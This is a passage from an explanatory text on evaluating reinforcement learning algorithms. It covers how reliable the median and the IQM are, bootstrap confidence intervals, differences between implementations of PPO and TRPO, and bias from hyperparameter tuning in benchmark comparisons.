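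The mean also depends heavily on one doubtful reference score. *Atari-5* and *Agent57* list 0 as the random score for Video Pinball, but Toromanoff and colleagues give 15,721. Using 0 lowers ACER's normalised score on that game from 99.2 to 8.8 and PPO's from 15.0 to 2.1, which shrinks ACER's lead in the 49-game mean from 1.94 to 0.36. The median, IQM and capped mean over the 49 games don't change.

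### One hundred runs on each Atari 100k game

To find out how much such summaries vary by chance, Agarwal and colleagues studied five algorithms on the 26 games of Atari 100k: DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR. All five build on Rainbow and date from 2019 to 2021, so their ranking is now only of historical interest. They trained each algorithm 100 times per game and scored each run by its average over 100 evaluation episodes after training. Including a second version of DrQ and extra runs of DER, the study took 18,200 runs and between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time. They then drew many small samples from these runs to simulate experiments with only three, five or ten runs per game.

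At the time, most papers on this benchmark compared medians from three or five runs. These medians varied so much between small experiments that some published ones were far from the expected value for that number of runs. OTR did better than DER in the published results, but the larger study suggested that DER may be better.

The sample median is also biased, unlike the sample mean. Suppose an algorithm always scores 0 on one game and 0.5 on another, and on a third it scores 0 or 2 with equal probability. The true averages are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the true median is 0.5. With one run per game, the sample median is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, so its expected value is only 0.25. The expected value rises to 0.375 with two runs per game and about 0.47 with five.

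The bias can also go the other way. SPR's expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from its median with 100, more than a third of its 0.08 lead over the second version of DrQ. The IQM was much less biased. Between three and 100 runs, SPR's expected median changed by 0.05 and its expected IQM by 0.006.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the median needed 50 to 100 runs per game before its uncertainty became small, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly assumed were enough. Few groups could do that many runs.

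They also tested how many runs it takes to detect a known improvement. They drew two sets of SPR runs and raised the scores in one set by a fixed percentage to represent an algorithm that was better by that much. With medians, they needed 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement reliably and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. Even with 100 runs each, the medians of two unchanged sets could differ by 20%. The IQM detected the same improvements with far fewer runs, because it averages the middle half of all the scores, whereas the median depends on one or two games.

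### The stratified bootstrap

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting every summary with a confidence interval from a stratified bootstrap:

1. Arrange the normalised scores by task, with N runs for each.
2. For each task separately, draw N scores at random from that task's own runs, allowing repeats.
3. Calculate the summary, such as the IQM, from the new set of scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions for most summaries.
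5. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

Suppose the scores are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 on one task and 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 on another, with an overall mean of 0.85. One resample might contain 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 from the first task and 1.0, 1.0 and 1.5 from the second, which gives a mean of 0.87. Drawing separately for each task keeps the mix of tasks the same in every resample. If the researcher drew all six scores from one pool, some resamples would contain mostly runs from the easier task, and the interval would include variation in the task mix, which stays fixed when the experiment is repeated.

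To check these intervals, Agarwal and colleagues trained DER 200 times per game and drew 10,000 small experiments from those runs. They counted how often an experiment's interval contained the value computed from all 200 runs. The percentile method above did better than three more elaborate versions of the bootstrap. Its coverage was close to 95% for both the median and the IQM with about ten or more runs per game. With three runs, the intervals were too narrow.

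Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs, but their advice concerns a comparison on one task. With three runs on one task, a resample consists entirely of the worst run one time in 27, or 3.7% of the time. Because this is more than 2.5%, the nominal 95% interval extends from the worst run to the best. If returns are symmetric around the true mean, all three runs fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, and the interval then misses it.

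Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 runs, and errors in estimating the spread on different games partly cancel out. One error remains however many tasks there are: as on a single task, the resampled means vary too little. For bell-shaped scores, this gives roughly the following coverage for a nominal 95% interval:

| Runs per task | Mean on one task | Mean over many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 89% |
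| 5 | 85% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 94% |

Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap confidence intervals for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games even 30 were too few. For summaries over all 26 games, five to ten runs per game were enough. More resamples don't compensate for too few runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses 50,000 resamples on 56 Atari games, but its intervals are probably somewhat too narrow because it has only three runs per game.

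Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic in *Position*. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 small, classic tasks, then sampled from the results to simulate experiments of different sizes. With all tasks weighted equally, the bootstrap intervals needed at least 50 to 100 runs per task to be reliable. Even with 100 runs, the average interval was 0.15 wide on a scale where scores mostly lie between 0 and 1.

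Part of the disagreement probably arises because Jordan and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once. They also scaled scores by the algorithms' own average results, which added uncertainty. They used the mean, which is more sensitive to extreme runs than the IQM, and about half as many tasks. Ten runs per task is therefore a reasonable guide for the IQM of one algorithm on a suite like Atari 100k, but it isn't a general rule.

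### Older rankings with intervals

Agarwal and colleagues also applied their methods to published results on three other benchmarks. On Atari, they compared eight algorithms after 200 million frames, using 55 games with sticky actions and mostly five runs per game. The M-IQN paper had claimed that M-IQN beat Rainbow on the median, but the two intervals overlapped heavily. The intervals for C51 and a version of DQN with a newer optimiser also overlapped heavily, although researchers had considered C51 substantially better than DQN.

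The ranking of the algorithms also depended on the summary statistic. On James Bond, M-IQN and DreamerV2 both scored more than 50 times the human's gain over random play, which alone adds about 0.9 to each algorithm's mean over 55 games. A larger share of IQN's runs than Rainbow's scored above 2, but a smaller share scored above lower thresholds. Newer algorithms tended to do better on the median and IQM but worse on the optimality gap. Much of their progress came on games where agents already beat the human, and they seemed to do worse on games where agents were still behind.

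On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms didn't consistently rank above the ones they claimed to improve on.

The researchers calculated the probability of improvement on Procgen for pairs of algorithms where one algorithm's paper had claimed it beat the other, using ten runs on each of the 16 games. Several of the claimed improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%. The probability for UCB-DrAC against PLR was between 40% and 50%, so a run of UCB-DrAC was slightly more likely to lose to a run of PLR than to beat it.

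A probability of improvement of 60% means that the new algorithm's runs beat the other algorithm's about 60% of the time. It isn't the chance that the new algorithm is better on average, since with enough runs a researcher could be almost certain of that small advantage. If scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, a probability of improvement of 70% corresponds to a lead of about 0.74 standard deviations on each task. Detecting that lead on a single task would take about 29 runs per algorithm, by the earlier power formula.

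### Criticism of the IQM

The IQM drops the worst quarter of the scores, which may be the most important ones. Patterson and colleagues found rare, catastrophic failures of DQN on nearly every simple task they tried. In a spacecraft-landing task, some agents flew away and kept losing points until the episode was cut off. In another task, a few agents learned to jump off a cliff every time. An IQM over the runs on one of these tasks would exclude such failures.

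Patterson and colleagues consider the IQM more useful across a collection of tasks, where some games are almost trivial and others almost impossible, and add that it was designed for this purpose. Researchers still use it on single tasks. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plots learning curves of the IQM over seeds on each task, dropping the best quarter and the worst quarter of the runs at every timestep. If fewer than a quarter of the runs fail, the curve can look the same as if none had.

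Lim, Sha and colleagues object to the IQM on whole suites too.

*Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the interquartile mean removes entire games rather than unusual runs. The average scores of four earlier agents on Atari 100k ranged from 0.014 on Seaquest to 6.35 on Boxing. With differences that large, luck rarely moves a game out of the bottom or top quarter, so the same games drop out each time.

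The IQM can also average different games for different algorithms. In the eight-game example, the middle half of ACER's scores comes from Breakout, Boxing, Seaquest and one of the two games where its score is exactly 0. The middle half of PPO's comes from Boxing, Kangaroo, Gopher and Freeway. So ACER's lead in IQM, unlike a lead in the mean, is not an average of its leads on individual games.

Lim and colleagues wanted a summary that would expose uneven performance. DIAMOND, an agent that trains inside a learned simulation of each game, had a record mean of 1.46. But its average was 21 times as high on the 13 games that suited earlier agents as on the other 13, where it was the worst of the agents compared. They propose the harmonic mean of the averages on the two halves:

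2 × A × H / (A + H)

Here A is the average on the games that suit agents and H the average on the games that suit humans. DIAMOND's published figures imply that A is about 2.79 and H about 0.13, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.25. Doubling H would raise the ordinary mean by about 5% but nearly double the harmonic mean. Doubling A would raise the harmonic mean by only 2%.

This makes failures visible, but the split depends on how four particular agents performed, one game can still dominate the average within each half, and the formula makes little sense if either average is negative. Jordan and colleagues prefer the ordinary mean because anyone looking for an algorithm that works reliably on every task needs a summary that includes the worst results.

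*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* changes the weights of the tasks instead. It sets them through a game between two players, where one picks algorithms and the other picks tasks and reference algorithms to lower their scores. This prevents an algorithm from ranking first only because the weights happen to suit it. The paper also proves that its intervals are valid, but Agarwal and colleagues note that the method needs 1,000 to 10,000 runs per task.

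### Intervals or significance tests

Colas and colleagues call checking for statistical significance "the first mandatory step towards reproducible science", but Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests. They argue that a test reduces the evidence to a yes or no, and that readers often take a non-significant result as proof that there is no difference. Even a trivial improvement becomes significant with enough runs. In their data, SPR's lead over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs per game, but it was with more.

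Confidence intervals and significance tests use nearly the same mathematics. A 95% interval for the difference between two algorithms excludes zero when a matching test at the 5% level finds a significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues describe a probability of improvement as significant when its interval lies entirely above 50%.

A confidence interval gives more information than a significance test because it also shows how large the difference could be. With five runs per game, the interval for SPR's lead over DrQ on the median was −0.09 to 0.18. A test would show only that the lead was not significant. The interval shows that the data were compatible with both a substantial improvement and a moderate loss, so the experiment was too small to settle the question.

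A confidence interval can replace a significance test only if it is for the difference between the two algorithms. Separate intervals for each algorithm, like the bands on learning curves, can overlap even when the difference is significant. Intervals also need the same correction for multiple comparisons as tests. Tests remain useful when a researcher has to make a decision by a rule fixed in advance, such as whether to stop adding runs.

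### Tasks outside the suite

A stratified bootstrap that resamples only runs estimates how much the result would change if someone repeated the experiment on the same games. It doesn't cover how the algorithm would perform on other games. Suppose the tasks were a random sample from a larger population. Let T be the variance between the true averages of different tasks, and B the variance between runs on one task. With M tasks and N runs on each, the variance of the overall mean is about

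T/M + B/(M · N)

The usual interval includes only the second term. For example, with 26 games, five runs per game, and a standard deviation of 1 between games and 0.3 between runs, the standard error is 0.026 for the same 26 games and 0.20 for new ones. Adding runs barely reduces the 0.20, because only more games can shrink the first term. When two algorithms are compared, T is the variance of their difference across games. This is often smaller than the variance of either algorithm's scores, because both tend to score well on the same games.

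A researcher can include this uncertainty by resampling the tasks as well as the runs. When Agarwal and colleagues did this for the 55 Atari games, the intervals became much wider. They suggest the method when there are only one or two runs per task, because it doesn't require many runs of each.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) measured the effect for AI agents that operate computer programs. In a simulation based on real test results, intervals that resampled only repeated attempts at the same tasks contained the true overall score 17% of the time. Also resampling the software configurations raised this to 56%, and adding the scenarios raised it to 95%. The paper defines the true score over tasks the agent might encounter, so intervals that treat the test tasks as fixed were bound to miss it often.

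Atari games are not a random sample from any clear population, so even the wider interval is only a rough guide to performance on new tasks. A narrow interval over a fixed suite can support a claim about those games, but it is not evidence that an algorithm is better across reinforcement learning tasks in general.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Agarwal and colleagues released their methods as a Python library, rliable, which many researchers now use. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* teaches the IQM and performance profiles. In *Three Steps at a Time*, Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026) use rliable to calculate stratified 95% intervals for a method that learns from sequences of actions. They had only means and standard deviations for baselines copied from another paper, so they simulated runs from those figures. To do this, they had to assume how the scores were distributed,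 which would be unnecessary if papers published the results of every run.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests Atari agents on modified versions of their games. Some games have more modified versions than others, so it averages the results across each game's versions before calculating the interquartile mean (IQM). Otherwise, a game with five versions would count five times as much as a game with one.

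Many papers also report more than one summary. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) compares a new Atari 100k agent with an earlier one, BBF, and with an enlarged version of BBF. It reports IQMs with 95% intervals, a performance profile and the number of games won. The new agent beat BBF on 15 of 26 games and the enlarged version on 19. If each game were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 11 would happen 56% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 19 to 7 about 3% of the time. The win count is therefore almost no evidence of a difference from BBF, but fairly good evidence of a difference from the enlarged version.

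Extra summaries are most useful when they disagree. *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, reports the IQM, median, mean, optimality gap and probability of improvement. One version of its method ranked second on the IQM but fifth on the median for one of its two measures, because some of its runs collapsed on the two hardest mazes. The paper cites this as a reason to prefer the IQM, which it says reflects typical performance. But someone who can train only once has reason to choose a different algorithm because of those collapses.

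*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) uses the IQM and optimality gap and treats the choice of summary as largely settled. Even so, it found that the algorithm that appeared best depended on the metric, the training data and how much each algorithm was tuned.

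## Unequal tuning and different implementations

If a researcher tunes a new algorithm for weeks but runs an older one with settings copied from another paper, running more seeds won't make the comparison fair. More seeds give a more precise estimate of the performance gap between the two programs, but that gap includes the effect of the unequal tuning.

Suppose two algorithms are equally good when both have suitable settings, but a poor learning rate lowers the older one's mean return by 500 points. If returns have a standard deviation of 500, the effect size is 1. By the power figures given earlier, Welch's test would find a significant difference in 27% of comparisons with five runs per algorithm and in 86% with 20. The difference between these two programs is real, but it comes from the learning rate, so it would be wrong to conclude that the new algorithm is better. Extra runs make the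 researcher more likely to draw that conclusion.

Settings often matter more than seeds. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* compares the two in offline learning, where agents learn from a fixed dataset instead of by trial and error. The researchers tried about 200 settings of each algorithm on each dataset. Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 algorithm-dataset pairs, and in 83% with outlying settings removed. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. The algorithms did not include PPO or TRPO, so the percentages may not carry over to them, but the results suggest that seeds become the main concern only after a search has found good settings.

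### Three meanings of "better"

A claim that one algorithm is better can mean that it scores higher when researchers tune both for each task, that it scores higher with one setting for all tasks, or that it depends less on its settings. These invented normalised scores show how the answers can differ:

| Algorithm and learning rate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
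| A, high | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| B, low | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| B, high | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |

With tuning for each task, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.8. With a single setting, B leads by 0.75 to 0.60. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define an algorithm's sensitivity as the difference between its two scores:

sensitivity = average of the best scores on each task − best average of any single setting

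This gives a sensitivity of 0.30 for A and 0.05 for B. Low sensitivity is not enough to recommend an algorithm, since one that fails at every setting has a sensitivity of 0. Adkins and colleagues therefore plot sensitivity against the score each algorithm gets with per-task tuning.

The study applied the method to PPO and several variants that normalise its inputs, advantages or value estimates, using 4.3 million runs on versions of the MuJoCo tasks in Brax, a fast robot simulator. The variants that raised PPO's tuned score also raised its sensitivity, and the others had little effect on performance, although some researchers had expected normalisation to make PPO easier to tune. If a variant's sensitivity rises by more than its tuned score, its best single setting performs worse than PPO's. A paper that tunes for each task could then report an improvement even though people who use one fixed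 setting would get lower scores.

Measuring sensitivity also takes many runs. The first term in the formula uses the best setting for each task separately, so lucky results inflate it more than they inflate the second term. An experiment with few runs therefore tends to overstate an algorithm's sensitivity. Adkins and colleagues used 200 runs per setting.

### One algorithm in three codebases

Two programs can implement the same published algorithm and still perform very differently. In 2017, Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO from three public codebases, with the same policy network (two layers of 64 units) and the same main hyperparameters. These are the mean returns over five runs, with standard errors:

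| Codebase | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRPO code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

On HalfCheetah, Welch's test between the first and last rows gives a p-value of about 0.001, so a researcher who gave the two programs different names could report a highly significant improvement. A new algorithm that scored 1,500 would beat TRPO in two codebases and lose to it in the third. The ranking of codebases also changed between environments, with the Baselines version last on HalfCheetah and first on Hopper. DDPG's results varied across codebases too, with average returns on HalfCheetah of 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573 in three of them.

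Using identical settings for every algorithm doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Henderson and colleagues also replaced the policy network with a larger one, of 400 and 300 units, while leaving the other settings alone:

| Policy network | PPO, HalfCheetah | DDPG, HalfCheetah | PPO, Hopper | DDPG, Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 2,201 | 4,198 | 2,790 | 1,632 |
| 400, 300 | −1,180 | 5,579 | 61 | 1,419 |

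The larger network helped DDPG on HalfCheetah but made PPO fail on both HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Hopper, it reversed the ranking of the two algorithms. The researchers found that each update changed PPO's policy far more with the larger network, with an average KL divergence 33.5 times as high. They suggest that PPO would need a different learning rate or clipping range to compensate. PPO failed with the larger network under settings chosen for the smaller one, so it might still work with others.

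Researchers still choose different networks for different algorithms. *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two layers of 64 units for PPO and, on most tasks, three layers of 256 for SAC and TD3. Wider layers made PPO worse on several of the paper's tasks.

### PPO and TRPO with the same extras

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, asked how much of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from the algorithm itself. They found nine additions in OpenAI's PPO code that the 2017 paper barely described or left out. These include rescaling and clipping rewards and observations, and limiting how quickly the critic's predictions can change. TRPO's code lacked these additions, although most work with any policy-gradient algorithm.

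The researchers therefore tested both algorithms with and without the extras, using at least 80 agents for each average:

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without extras | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison, PPO with extras against TRPO without them, gives PPO a lead of 501 points on Walker2d. Without extras on either side, PPO is 56 points behind, and with extras on both sides it leads by 242. Averaging over the two versions of each algorithm separates the two effects:

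| Change | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the extras | +408 | +397 | +288 |
| Using PPO's update instead of TRPO's | +93 | +73 | −68 |

On these tasks, the extras mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Engstrom and colleagues even write that the core algorithm doesn't seem to have a significant effect once TRPO and PPO have the same extras. Their intervals contradict this on Humanoid, where TRPO with extras scored 979 to 1,083 and PPO with extras scored 785 to 827. Part of that gap may come from unequal tuning, because they searched over configurations of the extras for TRPO but took PPO's configuration from OpenAI's code.

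Engstrom and colleagues also removed PPO's clipping, kept the other extras available, and tuned the resulting algorithm. It scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, and was clearly worse than PPO only on Walker2d. In the 2017 PPO paper, by contrast, the unclipped objective had an average normalised score of −0.39. A likely reason for the difference is the learning rate. Schulman and colleagues kept the other settings fixed when they removed clipping, while Engstrom and colleagues searched again and chose learning rates five to eight times lower than PPO's. Removing one component without retuning the rest can make that component look indispensable, even when a smaller step size would provide much of the same benefit.

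### More than fifty choices in one program

Another way to remove codebase differences is to build every option into one program. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) did this for more than 50 choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. Many choices interact, such as the learning rate and the minibatch size, and changing one at a time can mislead, so the researchers grouped related choices and sampled random combinations within each group. They compared options by the 95th percentile of their scores, which is roughly the score a researcher could expect to reach after trying 20 random combinations.

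These are some of their findings:

| Detail | What it does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Observation normalisation | Rescales each input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 | Crucial on every task except Hopper |
| Small weights in the policy's last layer | Keeps the first actions close to zero | Raised performance on Humanoid by 66% |
| Value normalisation | Rescales the critic's targets | Crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, harmful on Walker2d |
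| Learning-rate decay | Shrinks the updates gradually to zero | 15% gain on Ant, very little elsewhere |
| Value clipping | Limits changes in the critic's predictions | Harmful |
| Advantage normalisation | Rescales the advantages in each minibatch | Little effect |

Small initial weights made more difference on Humanoid than many published improvements, though papers rarely mention them. Value clipping did not help, even though it was part of OpenAI's PPO code.

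The study's results also favour PPO's clipped objective more than Engstrom and colleagues' results do. In the same program, it beat five other policy objectives on four of the five tasks and was among the best on HalfCheetah. When each objective had its best objective-specific settings, PPO's still led on Humanoid and Ant, which were not among the seven tasks in the PPO paper's search. However, the comparison did not include TRPO, and the starting configuration was close to PPO's defaults, which may have favoured PPO.

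Some findings conflict with earlier ones. Henderson and colleagues usually got the best results with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, whereas Andrychowicz and colleagues found that tanh units worked best and ReLU worst. Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO needed learning-rate decay to reach its highest scores. The value of an implementation detail depends on the rest of the program, so best practices from one codebase may not suit another.

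*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists what a programmer has to match to reproduce OpenAI's results. Thirteen details apply to every task, nine to Atari, nine to robots, and six to special kinds of network or action. One detail missing from the PPO paper is a small constant in the optimiser, which OpenAI set to 10⁻⁵ although PyTorch's default is 10⁻⁸.

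Even "the official implementation" is ambiguous, because OpenAI kept revising the code. These are average scores for three versions:

| Version | Breakout | Pong | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 paper | 274.8 | 20.7 | 1,590 |
| 2018 | 114.3 | 13.7 | 1,299 |
| 2020 | 409.3 | 20.6 | 2,628 |

A new algorithm that scores 300 on Breakout would beat the 2017 and 2018 versions of PPO but not the 2020 version. Scores from other libraries vary even more. On HalfCheetah, PPO's published averages range from about 1,670 to 9,664, but the highest came after 44 million training steps and many of the others after one to three million. According to an ICLR Blog Track post, results agreed more among libraries that copied the details of the 2020 version. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* accordingly teaches that PPO's implementation is part of the algorithm.

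### Tuning in the PPO paper

Schulman and colleagues chose PPO's clipping range, ε = 0.2, as the best of three values on seven MuJoCo tasks. They then used that value to compare PPO with TRPO and four other methods, again on MuJoCo. The paper describes the other methods as "tuned implementations" but doesn't give the ranges or the number of settings tried, so readers can't tell whether they were tuned as thoroughly as PPO.

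Luck in the choice of ε probably added little to the score. If runs on each task had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the paper's normalised scale, an average over 21 runs would have a standard error of 0.044, and choosing the best of three equally good settings would raise the expected score by slightly less than 0.04. A bigger concern is that an ε of 0.2 may suit these seven tasks better than others. The results of Andrychowicz and colleagues on Humanoid and Ant are somewhat reassuring, though they also found that 0.1 or 0.5 worked better on some tasks.

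On Atari, the known tuning favours PPO's rivals. The PPO paper states that the A2C and ACER settings "were tuned to maximize performance on this benchmark", but it lists PPO's settings without explaining how the researchers chose them. If they didn't tune PPO on Atari, its results against ACER are more impressive than they look, but if they tuned it extensively, the comparison may have been even or have favoured PPO.

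### Choosing and testing on the same runs

Reporting the highest average from many settings creates the same kind of bias as reporting the best of several runs. If k settings are equally good and each gets n runs with a standard deviation of σ, the winner's expected score is too high by

c × σ / √n

where c is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard bell curve. With three runs per setting and a standard deviation of 500, the bias is:

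| Settings tried | c | Expected excess |
|---|---|---|

| 10 | 1.54 | 444 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 649 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 793 |

The bias is smaller when one setting is clearly better than the others, because luck then has less influence on which one is chosen. More runs per setting also reduce the bias, but halving it takes four times as many runs.

Training new agents with fresh seeds after choosing the setting gives an unbiased estimate of that setting's average score, because the new runs had no part in the choice. Fresh seeds don't correct for unequal tuning, however. If one algorithm had 50 tuning tries and the other had one, the new runs will give unbiased scores for a well-tuned program and a poorly tuned one.

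In *RLDISCOVER* (October 2026), a language model wrote 240 candidate programs for each task. The researchers used short training runs to narrow these to five, trained each of the five at full length with three seeds, and selected the highest scorer. As a check, they retrained the selected PPO and DQN programs, which scored lower than they had during selection on seven of nine tasks and higher on two. The drops ranged from 0.001 to 0.071 on a normalised scale. On Hopper, 0.071 would be 284 points.

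This is the direction expected from selection bias, but nine tasks are weak evidence by themselves, since a fair coin would give at least seven heads in nine tosses 9% of the time. The new runs also reused seeds 0, 42 and 123 from the selection runs, so any luck tied to those seeds would have carried over and hidden part of the bias. Runs that share a seed are usually only weakly correlated, so this may not have mattered much, but new seeds would have removed the doubt without extra runs. The paper rightly reports the new scores instead of the selection scores.

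Its results also show how much a weak baseline can exaggerate an improvement. The researchers started some searches from their own version of SAC and others from a stronger open-source version with the same network size and hyperparameters. On the nine tasks where they did both, the median improvement was 20.1% over their own version and 2.6% over the open-source one. On HalfCheetah, the search raised their SAC's score from 5,094 to 9,054, which was still below the 11,002 that the open-source SAC scored before any search.

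For PPO, the median improvement was 83.6%, but the researchers had carried over budgets and hyperparameters from SAC without adjusting them. The evolved programs beat that version of PPO, but it is unknown how they would compare with a well-tuned one.

### A fair tuning protocol

A fair comparison of algorithms needs rules for tuning as well as for testing:

1. Decide whether to tune for each task or to find one setting for all of them.
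2. Run the algorithms in the same codebase where possible, and check that each baseline matches its published results under the same task version and training length.
3. Give every algorithm the same search budget, and publish the ranges and the number of settings tried.
4. Choose the settings with one set of runs.
5. Test the chosen settings with new seeds, using enough runs to detect the difference of interest.

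If a researcher samples hyperparameter settings at random, the chance that at least one of k settings is in the best 5% is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. That is 23% for five settings, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50. An algorithm with a tuning budget of 50 settings will therefore usually end up closer to its best performance than one with a budget of five.

An equal tuning budget could mean the same number of settings or the same computing time for each algorithm. Equal computing time favors algorithms that need less computation, because researchers can test more settings. An algorithm with many hyperparameters is harder to tune in the same number of tries, and it is reasonable to include that disadvantage because its users would face it too. A new algorithm's budget should also include the trials a researcher ran while inventing it, although papers seldom count them.

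The search ranges need to be wide enough to contain the best values. Patterson and colleagues recommend plotting performance against each hyperparameter, with enough runs at every value, to see whether the peak lies inside the range. With many hyperparameters, a researcher can check whether the best settings cluster near the edges. *JumpStart* did this and found almost no difference in the typical case between the top 10% of settings and the rest of the search.

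Conclusions about hyperparameter sensitivity also depend on the range of values tested and on the tasks. Andrychowicz and colleagues called the discount factor one of the most important hyperparameters, but Tomilin and colleagues found in a 2026 study of safety-constrained robots that it mattered less than the learning rate.

Recent papers vary in how far they follow such rules. *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tunes most of its algorithms separately for each task and publishes the number of tuning runs. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) varies PPO's clipping range ε from 0.01 to 100 on one pole-balancing task. It finds no value much better than the default of 0.2 and uses that default everywhere. At ε = 100 there is effectively no clipping, so a flat result over that range may mean only that the task is insensitive to clipping. The paper also compares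 its method with tuned versions of SAC and MPO from separate codebases. These baselines make the test harder for the new method, but the comparison doesn't include a tuned PPO.

Tuning can change which algorithm appears best. When *JumpStart* replaced the published settings with tuned ones, an offline algorithm called IQL overtook another, BCQ, on both the IQM and the optimality gap. Simple imitation of the dataset's actions, often near the bottom of published tables, moved to about the middle.

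### The cost of tuning fairly

Suppose a researcher compares four algorithms on five tasks. For each algorithm and task, they try 50 settings with three seeds each, then test the best setting with 20 new seeds. That makes 150 tuning runs and 20 test runs per algorithm on each task, so the study needs 3,400 runs, of which only 400 are for testing. A typical full-length SAC run in *RLDISCOVER* takes about two GPU-hours, and at that rate the whole study would take roughly 6,600 GPU-hours.

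Even this covers only one search per algorithm. Another search might choose different settings, and an interval from the 20 test runs doesn't include that uncertainty. Supporting a claim about the algorithm together with its tuning procedure would require repeating the whole search several times.

Researchers can tune with less compute by looking for one setting that works across tasks, or by stopping poor candidates early. *RLDISCOVER*'s staged search took about 87 GPU-hours, whereas fully training every candidate would have taken about 1,330. However, short runs can eliminate a program that learns slowly but finishes well. A search that favors fast learners could be unfair to an algorithm like ACER, which overtook PPO late in training on some Atari games.

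*JumpStart* suggests trying 25 to 50 settings per algorithm as a practical compromise. In continuous control, most of the improvement came within that many tries, but the ranking of the algorithms took more tries to settle. The study used nearly a million GPU-hours. It released every trained policy with its score and settings, so later researchers can compare against well-tuned baselines without repeating the search.

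A group without the resources for a hyperparameter search can run every algorithm with its published defaults and limit its claim to those defaults. This favors algorithms such as PPO on the standard MuJoCo tasks, because their designers chose the defaults on those tasks.
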